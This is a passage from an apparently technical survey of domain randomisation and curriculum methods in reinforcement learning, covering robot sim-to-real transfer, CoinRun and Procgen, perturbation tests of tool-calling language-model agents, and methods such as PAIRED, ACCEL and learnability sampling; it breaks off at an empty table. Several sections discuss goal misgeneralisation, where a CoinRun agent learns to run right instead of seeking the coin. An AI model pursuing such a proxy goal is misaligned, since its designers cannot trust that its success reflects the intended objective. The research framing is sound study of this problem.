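Robot hands remain a common test. Some projects, such as *EigenDEXplore* (2026), now widen the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improves. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) examines a larger change, in which a policy controls a model of hand it did not train on. Randomisation raised its success rate from 80.1% to 85.7% and its average number of consecutive rotations from 3.6 to 4.4. The gain is modest, perhaps because this policy already transferred well through a shared description of what different hands can do.

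A test within simulation is easier to run, so it can include many more episodes. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor drone to balance an upright pendulum in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. One policy trained with fixed physics. For the other, the simulator multiplied the mass, inertia and motor response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random physics, the first policy averaged a reward of 439.89 and the second averaged 642.97, which is 46% higher.

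With so many episodes, luck in the test draws cannot explain the difference. But the change in physics may not have hurt the fixed policy, which averaged slightly less during training (427.98) than in the test. The randomised policy may have learned to balance better everywhere. Running both policies at the standard settings would test this. The drone's real flights don't show whether randomisation helped the pendulum policy to transfer, because they involved a different task, following a path.

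Simulated tests cannot replace tests on hardware, as Xu and Tran's experiments with a pendulum on a motorised cart show. They trained controllers to swing the pendulum up. In simulation, a controller trained without randomisation brought it near upright in all 100 clean trials and in 82 of 100 with severe noise. On the real cart, the same controller never got the pendulum close to upright. The simulated noise had not reproduced whatever made the real cart difficult. The only controller that worked on the real cart had trained with random values for three properties of the motor. But randomisation isn't always necessary, even on hardware. For the easier task of keeping the pendulum upright, a controller trained on one accurate model transferred directly.

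### New layouts

In robotics, the designer usually chooses ranges and draws unlimited samples from them. In games, researchers can vary the number of levels while keeping the generator the same. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) did this with CoinRun, a platform game built for the purpose. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with pits, obstacles and moving enemies between them. Touching a hazard ends the episode, and collecting the coin gives the only reward.

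"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment in which nine agents each trained for 256 million steps on the platform game CoinRun. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth met a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent was then tested on unseen levels from the same generator, and the experiment was repeated five times. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on new ones.

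These numbers depend on the network and the training method. A deeper network did better on new levels at every training set size. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues found that several techniques that discourage memorisation also improved results, including one that covers random patches of the image with coloured rectangles. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more than any of these, presumably because a memorised sequence of actions then stops working.

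The same pattern appeared across the 16 Procgen games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and new ones. In some games, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both.

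Another Procgen experiment shows that a training score can be misleading. The agents always played the same levels in the same order, starting again from the first after each failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put levels in random order, they found that the agents had progressed by memorising particular levels and had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

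Larger training sets sometimes raised the score on the training levels too. This is unusual in machine learning, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The Procgen researchers attribute it to the mix of easy and hard levels, since skills learned on the easy ones help with the hard ones. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result in the Procgen game Heist. A network with 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 15 did not learn a successful policy from the standard 200 to 500 levels, but mastered the game with unlimited levels. A few hundred levels may be too many for a small network to memorise and too few for it to find the general rule.

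### Diverse levels and readable networks

If a network has to work in thousands of levels, it should represent things that recur across them, such as enemies and coins. A network trained on only a few levels can instead respond to any detail that differs between them. Varied training might therefore make a network easier for people to understand.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Understanding RL Vision* by looking for interpretable features in the visual part of a CoinRun agent's network. These are patterns of activity that a person can match to something in the game. To check their labels, they edited the network so that it would stop responding to a chosen hazard, then looked at which hazards made the edited agent fail. If a feature labelled as one kind of enemy really detected that enemy, the agent should start running into it.

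"Understanding RL Vision" proposed a "diversity hypothesis" because its analysis depended on CoinRun's varied levels. The hypothesis predicts that agents become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse. The paper supported this by measuring how interpretability relates to performance on new levels. The evidence comes from one game, and the relation could have other causes. The evidence also concerns what a network detects rather than what the agent pursues, so a network may contain a clear coin detector even if the agent is not heading for the coin.

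### Language-model agents that use tools

Researchers have recently applied domain randomisation to language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a calendar. A developer gives the model a list of tools with their names, descriptions and inputs, and the model must choose one and fill in its inputs. Most tests use tidy requests and reliable tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between these tests and real use as another gap between simulation and reality.

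They started with 199 clean tasks from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure in real software or on published research. The disturbances fall into four groups, named after parts of a decision process:

- Observation: the request contains typos, or the request or a tool description has different wording.
- Action: the list contains an extra tool, often with the same name as the right one.
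- Reward: the names and descriptions give misleading hints about cost or speed. The scoring rule itself does not change.
- Transition: the first call fails, for example with a timeout, and the model gets another turn.

Across 21 models, observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, transition disturbances by about 30 and reward disturbances by about 40. Under reward disturbances, models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were more accurate on undisturbed tasks, but disturbances did not reliably reduce their accuracy by less. One 32-billion-parameter model lost 51 points under reward disturbances, compared with 43 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. None of the 21 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

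Zhou and colleagues tested whether randomisation helps by training a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing reinforcement-learning recipe. They kept the training code but replaced the recipe's 4,000 clean tasks with disturbed versions, drawn evenly from the 16 kinds of disturbance in the first three groups. They left out the transition group because a failed call happens while the agent is running and cannot be written into a fixed training example. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost under each group of disturbances, compared with clean tasks.

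| Disturbance | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition (absent from training) | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on clean tasks was about 64% either way, so the added robustness did not visibly reduce it. The loss from reward disturbances fell by 26%. Training made no difference on action disturbances, even though it included them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that telling apart tools with the same name depends more on the model's capacity than on its training data.

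The most surprising improvement was in the transition group, where the loss fell by 27% although the model had never trained on a failed call. The model seems to have improved by becoming more persistent. After a failed call, the model trained on clean tasks gave up without calling a tool in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428. The model trained on disturbed tasks gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 462, so most of its extra attempts succeeded.

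Another test measured how much of the benefit of training on some disturbances carried over to others. On tasks with reward disturbances, accuracy was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on only observation and action disturbances, and 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included reward disturbances. So a little over a third of the improvement came without any training on reward disturbances.

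These results come from one small model and from tasks that need a single correct call. The reported margins of error account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. Misleading names and descriptions still cut the model's accuracy by about half.

### What a success rate measures

In CoinRun, Procgen and the drone experiment, the test levels come from the same family as the training levels, so a good score means that the policy handles new samples from the training distribution. Three of the four groups in *AgentRobustBench* are similar, since the tasks are new but the kinds of disturbance are not.

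Tests on real robots are more demanding because they include the reality gap, but researchers usually build the simulator to resemble the robot and room they will use in the test. Fewer tests include changes that nobody had prepared for, and their results are mixed. The puck policy coped with the packet of crisps, and the tool-using model recovered from more failed calls, but the robot hand could not handle a ball.

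All of these experiments also measure success without checking which goal produced it. How much this matters depends on what the tests vary. The puck's target moves at random in every episode, so a policy that always pushed the puck to the middle of the table would score badly. A high success rate is therefore good evidence that the policy responds to the target. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right-hand end can collect the same reward in every level, whether there are 100 levels or two million. Distinguishing them requires a modified game with the coin placed elsewhere.

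## What does wider randomisation cost, and how is the range chosen?

A designer who randomises friction must also decide how far it should vary. Many designers rely on judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures with little tuning of the ranges, and leaves a systematic way of choosing them to future work. The choice matters because a range can be too wide as well as too narrow.

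### Choosing a speed before knowing the friction

Suppose a robot must choose its speed for a corner before it can sense the floor's friction. On a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$, it stays upright at any speed up to $10\mu$. Its return is its speed if it stays upright and −10 if it falls. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.6, so the best possible return there is 6. The table shows what happens if training draws $\mu$ uniformly from different ranges.

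| Training range of $\mu$ | Speed with the best average return | Return on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 7 | −10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

A robot trained on the range that excludes the real floor falls. The widest range includes the real floor, but a robot trained on it takes the corner at speed 2, a third of the speed that would be safe on that floor. At speed 3 it would fall in one out of eight training levels, and those falls would lose more reward than the extra speed gains in the others. A robot that could test the floor first and remember the result would avoid most of this slowdown.

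If the range is wider still, some levels may be impossible. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a motorised cart that has to balance near the middle of a frictionless slope. If the motor's maximum force is half the force of gravity on the cart, no policy can hold the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. If the angle is drawn uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees, two thirds of the levels are then unsolvable. Such levels use up training time and may also reduce performance. In two of the paper's simulated walking and swimming tasks, performance declined late in training, and Tiboni and colleagues suspect that very hard or impossible levels were the cause.

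### Measured costs

Wide randomisation failed most clearly when Tiboni and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's centre of mass was unknown, and the simulator varied 17 parameters in all. Ten policies trained on the full, fixed range succeeded in 0.02% of simulated trials and in none of 30 real ones. Training without randomisation succeeded in 15% of simulated trials and 4 of 30 real ones.

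Even when a policy can learn from a wide range, training may take longer. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, returned to OpenAI's block-turning task and trained new policies on four fixed ranges of increasing width. Training took longer as the range widened. They suspect that a hard enough task with a wide enough range would be impossible to learn from scratch, because the policy would almost never earn a reward.

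Randomisation can also make a competent policy slower or weaker. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged Laikago robot without randomising its physics, and it walked in the real world. When they randomised its masses, inertias, motor gains and delays, its top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

The drawback was larger for policies that received no estimate of the robot's velocity. In simulation, randomisation raised the delay that these policies could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but it lowered the extra load they could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the added tolerance did not help. On the real robot, these policies fell sideways with or without randomisation, because they lacked information that randomisation could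 not supply.

Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomising only the parameters that are badly wrong in the simulator. When they randomised only the delay, their standard policy could tolerate a delay of 32 milliseconds, up from 17. But their experiments switch randomisation on or off, so they cannot show whether narrower ranges would have done less harm.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) directly compares three sets of ranges for training a 100 kg humanoid. The friction coefficient, for instance, varied from 0.8 to 1.2 in the narrow set and from 0.4 to 1.6 in the wide one. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow set, 0.20 with the middle set and 0.27 with the wide set. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. All the ranges widened together, so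 it is unclear which parameter mattered.

Too much variation in appearance can also hurt performance. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2018), a robot arm learned to fold and hang cloth. Drawing texture colours evenly from all possible colours made the real robot perform significantly worse, although the paper gives no figures. The paper suggests this was because the network no longer had stable features to orient itself by.

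Most of the evidence favours randomising camera position. The cloth paper calls it essential for transfer, and it nearly tripled real-world success in tests by Jin and colleagues. The only hint of harm is that the cloth-folding policy sometimes repeatedly failed to grasp in simulation, which the researchers attribute to an occasional extreme camera position.

Extra variety can also stop helping. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid learned to open doors from camera images. When trained with no variation in appearance, it succeeded in 5 to 20% of trials. Training with a tenth of the available surface materials gave results within 4 to 8% of those from training with all of them.

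A wider range also cannot cover an error that no parameter describes. For example, a simulator with a simple motor model will never produce some kinds of friction inside a real gearbox, whatever its parameter values. Cha and colleagues instead gave each episode a small neural network with random weights, which took the robot's state as input and added torques to its joints. They tested this on the real humanoid with altered feet and added batteries, walking on a soft gym mat. The policies from all three training runs with ordinary randomisation failed, while those trained with random torques walked steadily.

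### Moving a boundary when the policy succeeds

Akkaya and colleagues wanted to avoid setting dozens of ranges by hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, gives every parameter a lower and an upper boundary. Both start at the value measured on the real robot, so training begins in a single level. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one parameter and one of its boundaries at random. Set the parameter to that boundary and draw all the others from their current ranges.
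2. Run the policy in this level and record how well it does.
3. Once there are enough results for that boundary, take their average. If it is above a high threshold, move the boundary outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Between these tests, draw every parameter from its current range and train as usual.

If friction starts at 0.8, for instance, its upper limit might rise to 0.85 after a run of good results, then to 0.9, and stop rising once the policy begins to drop the block. The ranges widen only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them, so the method is a kind of curriculum, although it adjusts ranges rather than picking individual levels.

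The table shows how many times in a row the real hand turned the block correctly, over ten trials for each policy, again with a limit of 50.

| How the ranges were set | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatically, with longer and larger-scale training | 32.0 | 42 |

The hand-set ranges came from the 2018 project, and both the robot and the simulator had changed since. The original 2018 policy had averaged 18.8 successes, but averaged only 4.0 on the newer set-up. Automatic randomisation therefore beat outdated ranges, and might not have beaten freshly tuned ones by as much. However, it was developed to avoid months of retuning. Some of the gain in the last row may come from the extra training rather than the wider ranges.

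The same method trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A standard solving algorithm computed the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

### Widening as far as success allows

Automatic domain randomisation tests one boundary at a time, and the original version spent half of its training time at boundaries. Tiboni and colleagues designed DORAEMON to adjust all the ranges together, using only the episodes that training produces anyway. The designer supplies a test for success, such as the box ending up within 3 cm of its target, and a minimum success rate $\alpha$. The method then looks for the most varied level distribution $\Lambda$ at which the policy $\pi$ still reaches that rate:

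$$\max_{\pi,\,\Lambda} \; \mathcal{H}(\Lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success} \mid \pi, \Lambda) \ge \alpha.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a single parameter drawn evenly from a range, it is the logarithm of the range's width. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of levels from the current distribution, run the policy in them, and mark each episode as a success or a failure.
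2. Update the policy with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Estimate the success rate under other distributions by reweighting the same episodes. If a friction value would be twice as common under a new distribution, each episode with that value counts double.
4. Move to the most spread-out distribution that is close to the current one and keeps the estimated success rate at $\alpha$ or above. If the current rate is already too low, first move to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success.

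Tiboni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in their experiments, which lets the distribution spread into levels that the policy cannot solve. On the slope from the earlier example, the cart can balance only at angles between −30 and 30 degrees. Drawing angles evenly between −60 and 60 degrees would meet the 50% requirement, although half of the levels would be impossible. Accepting some failures lets training reach the hardest solvable levels.

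On the box-pushing task, DORAEMON succeeded in 67% of simulated trials and 18 of 30 real ones. Automatic domain randomisation succeeded in 30% of simulated trials and 8 of 30 real ones, and LSDR, an earlier method that adjusts its distribution to do well over a given reference range, in 38% and 14 of 30. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real arm could be luck, since each method had only 30 real trials, but the simulated rates come from 10,000 trials per method. The designer still has to define success, and a lax definition allows the range to grow wide while performance stays mediocre.

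Active Domain Randomization works differently from OpenAI's similarly named method. As Tiboni and colleagues describe it, a second learned policy, the sampler, proposes parameter values within a fixed range. The agent trains in the resulting levels, and the sampler earns a reward when the agent's behaviour there differs noticeably from its behaviour at the normal settings. Over time, training concentrates on the values that change the agent's behaviour most. The designer still has to set the limits of the range.

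### Fitting the range to the target

None of these methods needs data from the real robot beyond its initial calibration. If such data is available, it can show where the range should lie. SimOpt alternates between simulation and reality:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of simulator parameters.
2. Run it on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Shift the distribution so that simulated runs look more like the real ones, then repeat.

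DROPO instead uses a fixed set of recordings and searches for a distribution under which the simulator reproduces them well. The search needs no new robot trials, but it cannot collect more data where the recordings are uninformative.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, object that a close match between simulated and real behaviour is only a proxy for the designer's goal, a high return on the real system. They optimise that return directly. Their procedure trains a policy on a candidate distribution, measures its return on the target, uses the result to choose better candidates, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate requires training a whole policy.

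They tested it by transferring from one physics simulator to a second, which stood in for reality. Compared with a default distribution centred on the first simulator's settings, the optimised distributions raised the return by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The smallest gains across five runs for each robot were 28% and 19%, respectively. The choice of distribution clearly mattered, but the procedure changed its centre as well as its width. Some of the gain may have come from moving the centre towards the second simulator's true values, which is closer to calibration than to choosing a width.

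### Better measurements or wider ranges?

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, separated those two effects. Their target was a simulated pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. They used between 0 and 50 trial runs on the target to estimate its mass and length, then trained a policy with a range of up to 50% either side of the estimate. They repeated each of the 25 combinations of trial runs and range ten times.

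Returns in this task are negative, and higher is better. Without measurements, the average return was between −771 and −717 at every randomisation width. Without randomisation, measurements from five trial runs raised it to about −420, and ten runs raised it to −344. Forty more runs barely improved it. With any measurements, zero width was always best, and the widest range gave returns 165 to 198 points lower than zero width.

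The unmeasured ranges centred on the initial guess never included the true mass, which might explain their poor results. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also trained on a range from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, which included the true values, but the return was still only −749. Widening the range helped significantly in only one follow-up test, which used no measurements and an initial guess even further from the truth.

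This result favours measuring first, but the experiment suited measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the training simulator could match the target exactly. Real robots have slack gears, delays and complicated contacts that no estimate of mass and length can capture. That may be why very wide ranges helped OpenAI's robot hand but hurt the pendulum. The widest ranges may also have needed more training than the fixed 75,000 steps. Randomising in simulation uses no robot time, so the experiment shows how wide to make the range for a given number of measurements, not how to divide resources between measuring and randomising.

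Relying on an estimate alone can also be risky. In the example from Fujinami and colleagues, it led to an unstable controller. On the pendulum, a small error only lowered the return.

### Giving the policy an estimate

The robot at the corner drives slowly because it does not know the friction. Giving a policy an estimate of the hidden parameters can therefore reduce the performance lost by training on a wide range. In pendulum experiments, Iannotta and colleagues varied gravity, length and mass between 0.1 and 2 times their usual values. A policy without information about these parameters scored −575 on average, while one that received the true values scored −384. With their best learned estimator, which used only recent movements, the average was −382, about the same as with the true values. When only the mass varied, the difference was much smaller, with averages of −175 without information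 and −148 with the true value.

On a real arm pushing boxes with different centres of mass, success rose from 32% without an estimator to 48% with one trained by predicting the next state. In the same test, an estimator trained to output the true parameters gave a slightly lower return than no estimator, the one exception to the gains that the paper's abstract reports in every setting.

An estimator also needs to observe a few movements before it can estimate anything, so it doesn't reduce the performance lost on decisions at the very start of an episode, such as the speed at the corner. On the pendulum, estimators that used 10 recent transitions mostly did slightly better than those that used 30. Iannotta and colleagues think this is because the longer window leaves the policy acting on incomplete information for longer.

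### Ranges and goals

Most of these methods judge a range by how well the policy performs or by how closely the range fits the target system. Neither criterion shows which goal the policy is pursuing. In CoinRun, automatic domain randomisation would keep widening the ranges for an agent that only runs right, just as it would for one that seeks the coin.

Suppose the designer adds the coin's position as another parameter, starting at the far right. An agent that runs right scores badly once the coin is off its path. Unless practice there teaches it to look for the coin, the low score moves the boundary back and removes the levels that would have exposed the problem. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, DORAEMON could keep such levels and still meet its target even if the agent failed all of them, as long as they made up no more than half of the total and the agent succeeded in the rest. Fitting the range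 to recordings of ordinary games would leave the coin at the far right.

Active Domain Randomization rewards its sampler for changes in the agent's behaviour instead of for the agent's success, but that would not help here either. An agent that always runs to the right behaves the same way wherever the coin is, so the sampler would earn no reward for moving it.

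## Do curricula prepare agents for new levels better than plain randomisation?

Automatic domain randomisation widens its ranges as the policy improves, but it still draws most levels at random within them. Other methods, known as unsupervised environment design, choose or build individual levels to suit what the agent can currently do. A program called the teacher scores each level and favours those with high scores, and the agent, called the student, trains on them. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score and where new levels come from.

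### Regret and minimax regret

Many teachers try to find levels with high regret. As in the bound by Chen and colleagues, this is the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Instead of the highest average return, the minimax-regret objective looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

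$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \; \text{Regret}(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the delivery robot from earlier has only its two gaits. The careful gait earns 7 everywhere, so its regret is 3 on rough floors, where the fast gait earns 10. The fast gait earns only 2 on slippery floors, so its regret there is 5. Minimax regret therefore favours the careful gait, even if only one floor in ten is slippery and the fast gait has the higher average return, at 9.2 to 7. A level in which the agent pursues the wrong goal can also have high regret, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret to counter goal misgeneralisation.

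A teacher that chose the levels with the lowest return would favour impossible ones. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* demonstrates this with a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that pushes on its joints. Once the adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better, so a teacher that maximised regret would not favour it.

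The same paper proves that the minimax regret policy, the one with the smallest maximum regret, never fails in a solvable level, however rare that level is, if some policy succeeds in every solvable level and the rewards for success and failure are clearly different. Suppose every success earns between 8 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 2. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level never has a regret of more than 2. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 6 there, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

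### Randomisation as a constant score

Let $U(\pi,\theta)$ be the score that a teacher gives level $\theta$ when the student's current policy is $\pi$. The teacher looks for the level distribution with the highest expected score:

$$\max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[U(\pi,\theta)\right].$$

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes domain randomisation as a teacher that gives every level the same score $c$. The expected score is then $c$ for every distribution of levels, so the teacher may as well draw levels at random.

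Comparing a curriculum with randomisation should therefore show whether a varying score is worth calculating, but many curricula also change where new levels come from, which can help on its own.

### PAIRED: a level generator and a second student

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which is rarely available. PAIRED, the method that *Emergent Complexity* introduced in 2020, estimates regret by training a second student. The first student is called the protagonist and the second the antagonist. Training repeats these steps:

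1. A neural network called the generator builds a level. For a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both students play several episodes in the level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

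If the antagonist's best return in a maze is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7. If a wall blocks the goal, both students and the generator get 0. The generator also gains little from a maze that both students solve easily. If faster solutions earn more, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

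In theory, the protagonist learns a minimax-regret policy if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which none can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training may never reach one. The regret estimate also misses any solvable level that the antagonist cannot yet solve.

In PAIRED's first results, its agents solved two difficult mazes designed by people in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either. Uniformly scattered blocks almost never line up into walls, so the randomised agents had rarely seen anything like a maze. The randomised agents did well in tests that changed only the number of scattered blocks.

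### Robust prioritised level replay: a buffer of useful levels

Training a generator is slow and often unstable. Prioritised level replay draws levels at random but keeps the most useful ones for reuse. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced a robust version, which works like this:

1. On some iterations, draw new levels at random. Run the student in them to estimate its regret, but do not train on the results.
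2. Store a new level in a buffer if its score is high enough, and discard the lowest-scoring level if the buffer is full.
3. On the other iterations, choose levels from the buffer, train the student on them and update their scores.

Because the student doesn't train on new levels, the teacher alone determines what it trains on. This gives this version the same guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED, a guarantee the original version lacked.

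*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* gives the rule for choosing levels from the buffer. The rule assigns most of the probability by score rank, giving the level with rank $k$ a weight of $(1/k)^{1/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ favours the top levels more strongly. With three levels and $\beta = 0.3$, these weights alone would give probabilities of about 89%, 9% and 2%. The rest of the probability goes to levels with old scores, because the student may have changed since the teacher last scored them.

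Level replay has no second student, so it needs another way to estimate regret. It uses the value network, a part of many reinforcement-learning agents that predicts the return from the current observation. The two usual scores are:

- Positive value loss is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(\hat{A}_t, 0)$, where $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how far the outcome after step $t$ exceeded the prediction. Disappointing outcomes count as zero.
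- Maximum Monte Carlo is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (R_{\max} - \hat{V}_t)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the student has ever had in that level and $\hat{V}_t$ is the prediction at step $t$.

### ACCEL: editing levels from the buffer

If useful levels are very rare, random draws may never find them. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), therefore makes small changes to levels that have already scored well. It adds three steps to level replay:

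1. After training on a level from the buffer, make a few random edits, such as adding or removing a wall.
2. Run the student in the edited level without training, and estimate its regret.
3. Add the edited level to the buffer if its score is high enough.

ACCEL can begin with almost empty levels because edits accumulate over many rounds. If an edit makes a level trivial or impossible, the level should get a low score, and ACCEL then drops it. ACCEL keeps edited levels that are just beyond the student's ability and edits them further.

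### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed a simpler score for tasks that end in either success or failure. If the student succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a level, the level's learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

The score $p(1-p)$ is 0 for levels the student never solves ($p=0$) or always solves ($p=1$). It is highest, at 0.25, for levels the student solves half the time, and falls to 0.09 at $p=0.9$. The factor $p$ reflects how often the student has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ reflects how much it could still improve.

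Their method, sampling for learnability, works as follows with its default settings:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the student in each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate $p(1-p)$ for each level and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. Train for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half from this set and half newly drawn.
4. Discard the set and start again with the improved student.

This requires many extra simulator episodes, which was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run thousands of episodes in parallel on a graphics processor.

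### What the regret estimates measured

Rutherford and colleagues developed this score after finding that the usual regret estimates were unreliable. They took an agent trained with level replay in JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots with distance sensors drive around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved, and calculated the scores for each.

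Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as highly as useful ones. The student therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. The likely cause is that a robot with such a limited view cannot predict its return accurately, which makes any score based on those predictions noisy.

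Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point to a further problem with both scores. When the student never solves a level, outcomes rarely exceed the prediction and the highest return stays low, so both scores are low whether the level is impossible or just hard. This keeps impossible levels out of training, but it also favours levels that the student already solves often.

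These failures are not evidence against regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues also tested a teacher that drew only solvable levels and scored them by the agent's failure rate, $1-p$, which is almost exactly the regret on such levels. It did about as well as sampling for learnability. The same score worked badly when the teacher also drew impossible levels, because those have $p=0$ and get the top score.

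Plain randomisation did much better in these experiments than in PAIRED's mazes. With several robots in JaxNav, the established regret-based methods failed to beat it, although sampling for learnability did. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but sampling for learnability did best on the hardest levels. To test this, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels and reran each agent on those where it had done worst.

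Running the agent again matters, because some levels look hard only through bad luck. In a simulation from the quadruped benchmark paper described below, an agent had a true success rate of 50% in every level and made four attempts at each. Without a second run, it appeared to succeed in only 19% of attempts in the worst quarter of levels.

### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes and other simple simulations. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas tested fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots: the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot and the W01-TEK, built at a Polish university. They trained each robot five times on each curriculum, for 350 runs in all.

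Each level is a patch of ground defined by eight numbers that control its slope, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. The policy receives no image or map of the ground, only readings from the robot's legs and body. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and finishes at least a set distance from its starting point. All fourteen methods train the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm and number of simulation steps, except that PAIRED's second student gets extra steps.

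Three of the fourteen are forms of domain randomisation, because their level distribution never changes. Full-range randomisation draws all eight numbers uniformly. Easy randomisation does the same, then shrinks every obstacle to a tenth of its drawn size. Mixed randomisation shrinks each level by a different random factor between 0 and 1. Gilewicz and colleagues included the easy and mixed versions as controls, to separate the effect of easier levels from the effect of choosing levels by a score.

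The terrain curriculum is a standard hand-designed method for legged robots. It keeps 256 patches of ground, each with ten steps of difficulty above flat, and starts each patch in the lower half of that range. A patch becomes one step harder if at least half of its 32 robots succeed, and one step easier if they cover less than half the distance they were told to walk. A patch that would go beyond the hardest step moves to a random step instead.

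The tests used four sets of levels for each of the five robots, 20 sets in all. Mild and medium levels are random levels shrunk to 25% and 50% of their original size. Full-difficulty levels come from the same distribution that full-range randomisation uses. The held-out levels are regular staircases, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method trained on. For each set, the top group contains the method with the best average and every method not significantly worse than it.

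The table gives success rates on the Go1 and the number of top groups each method reached across all five robots.

| Training method | Mild levels | Full difficulty | Held-out terrain | Top groups (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
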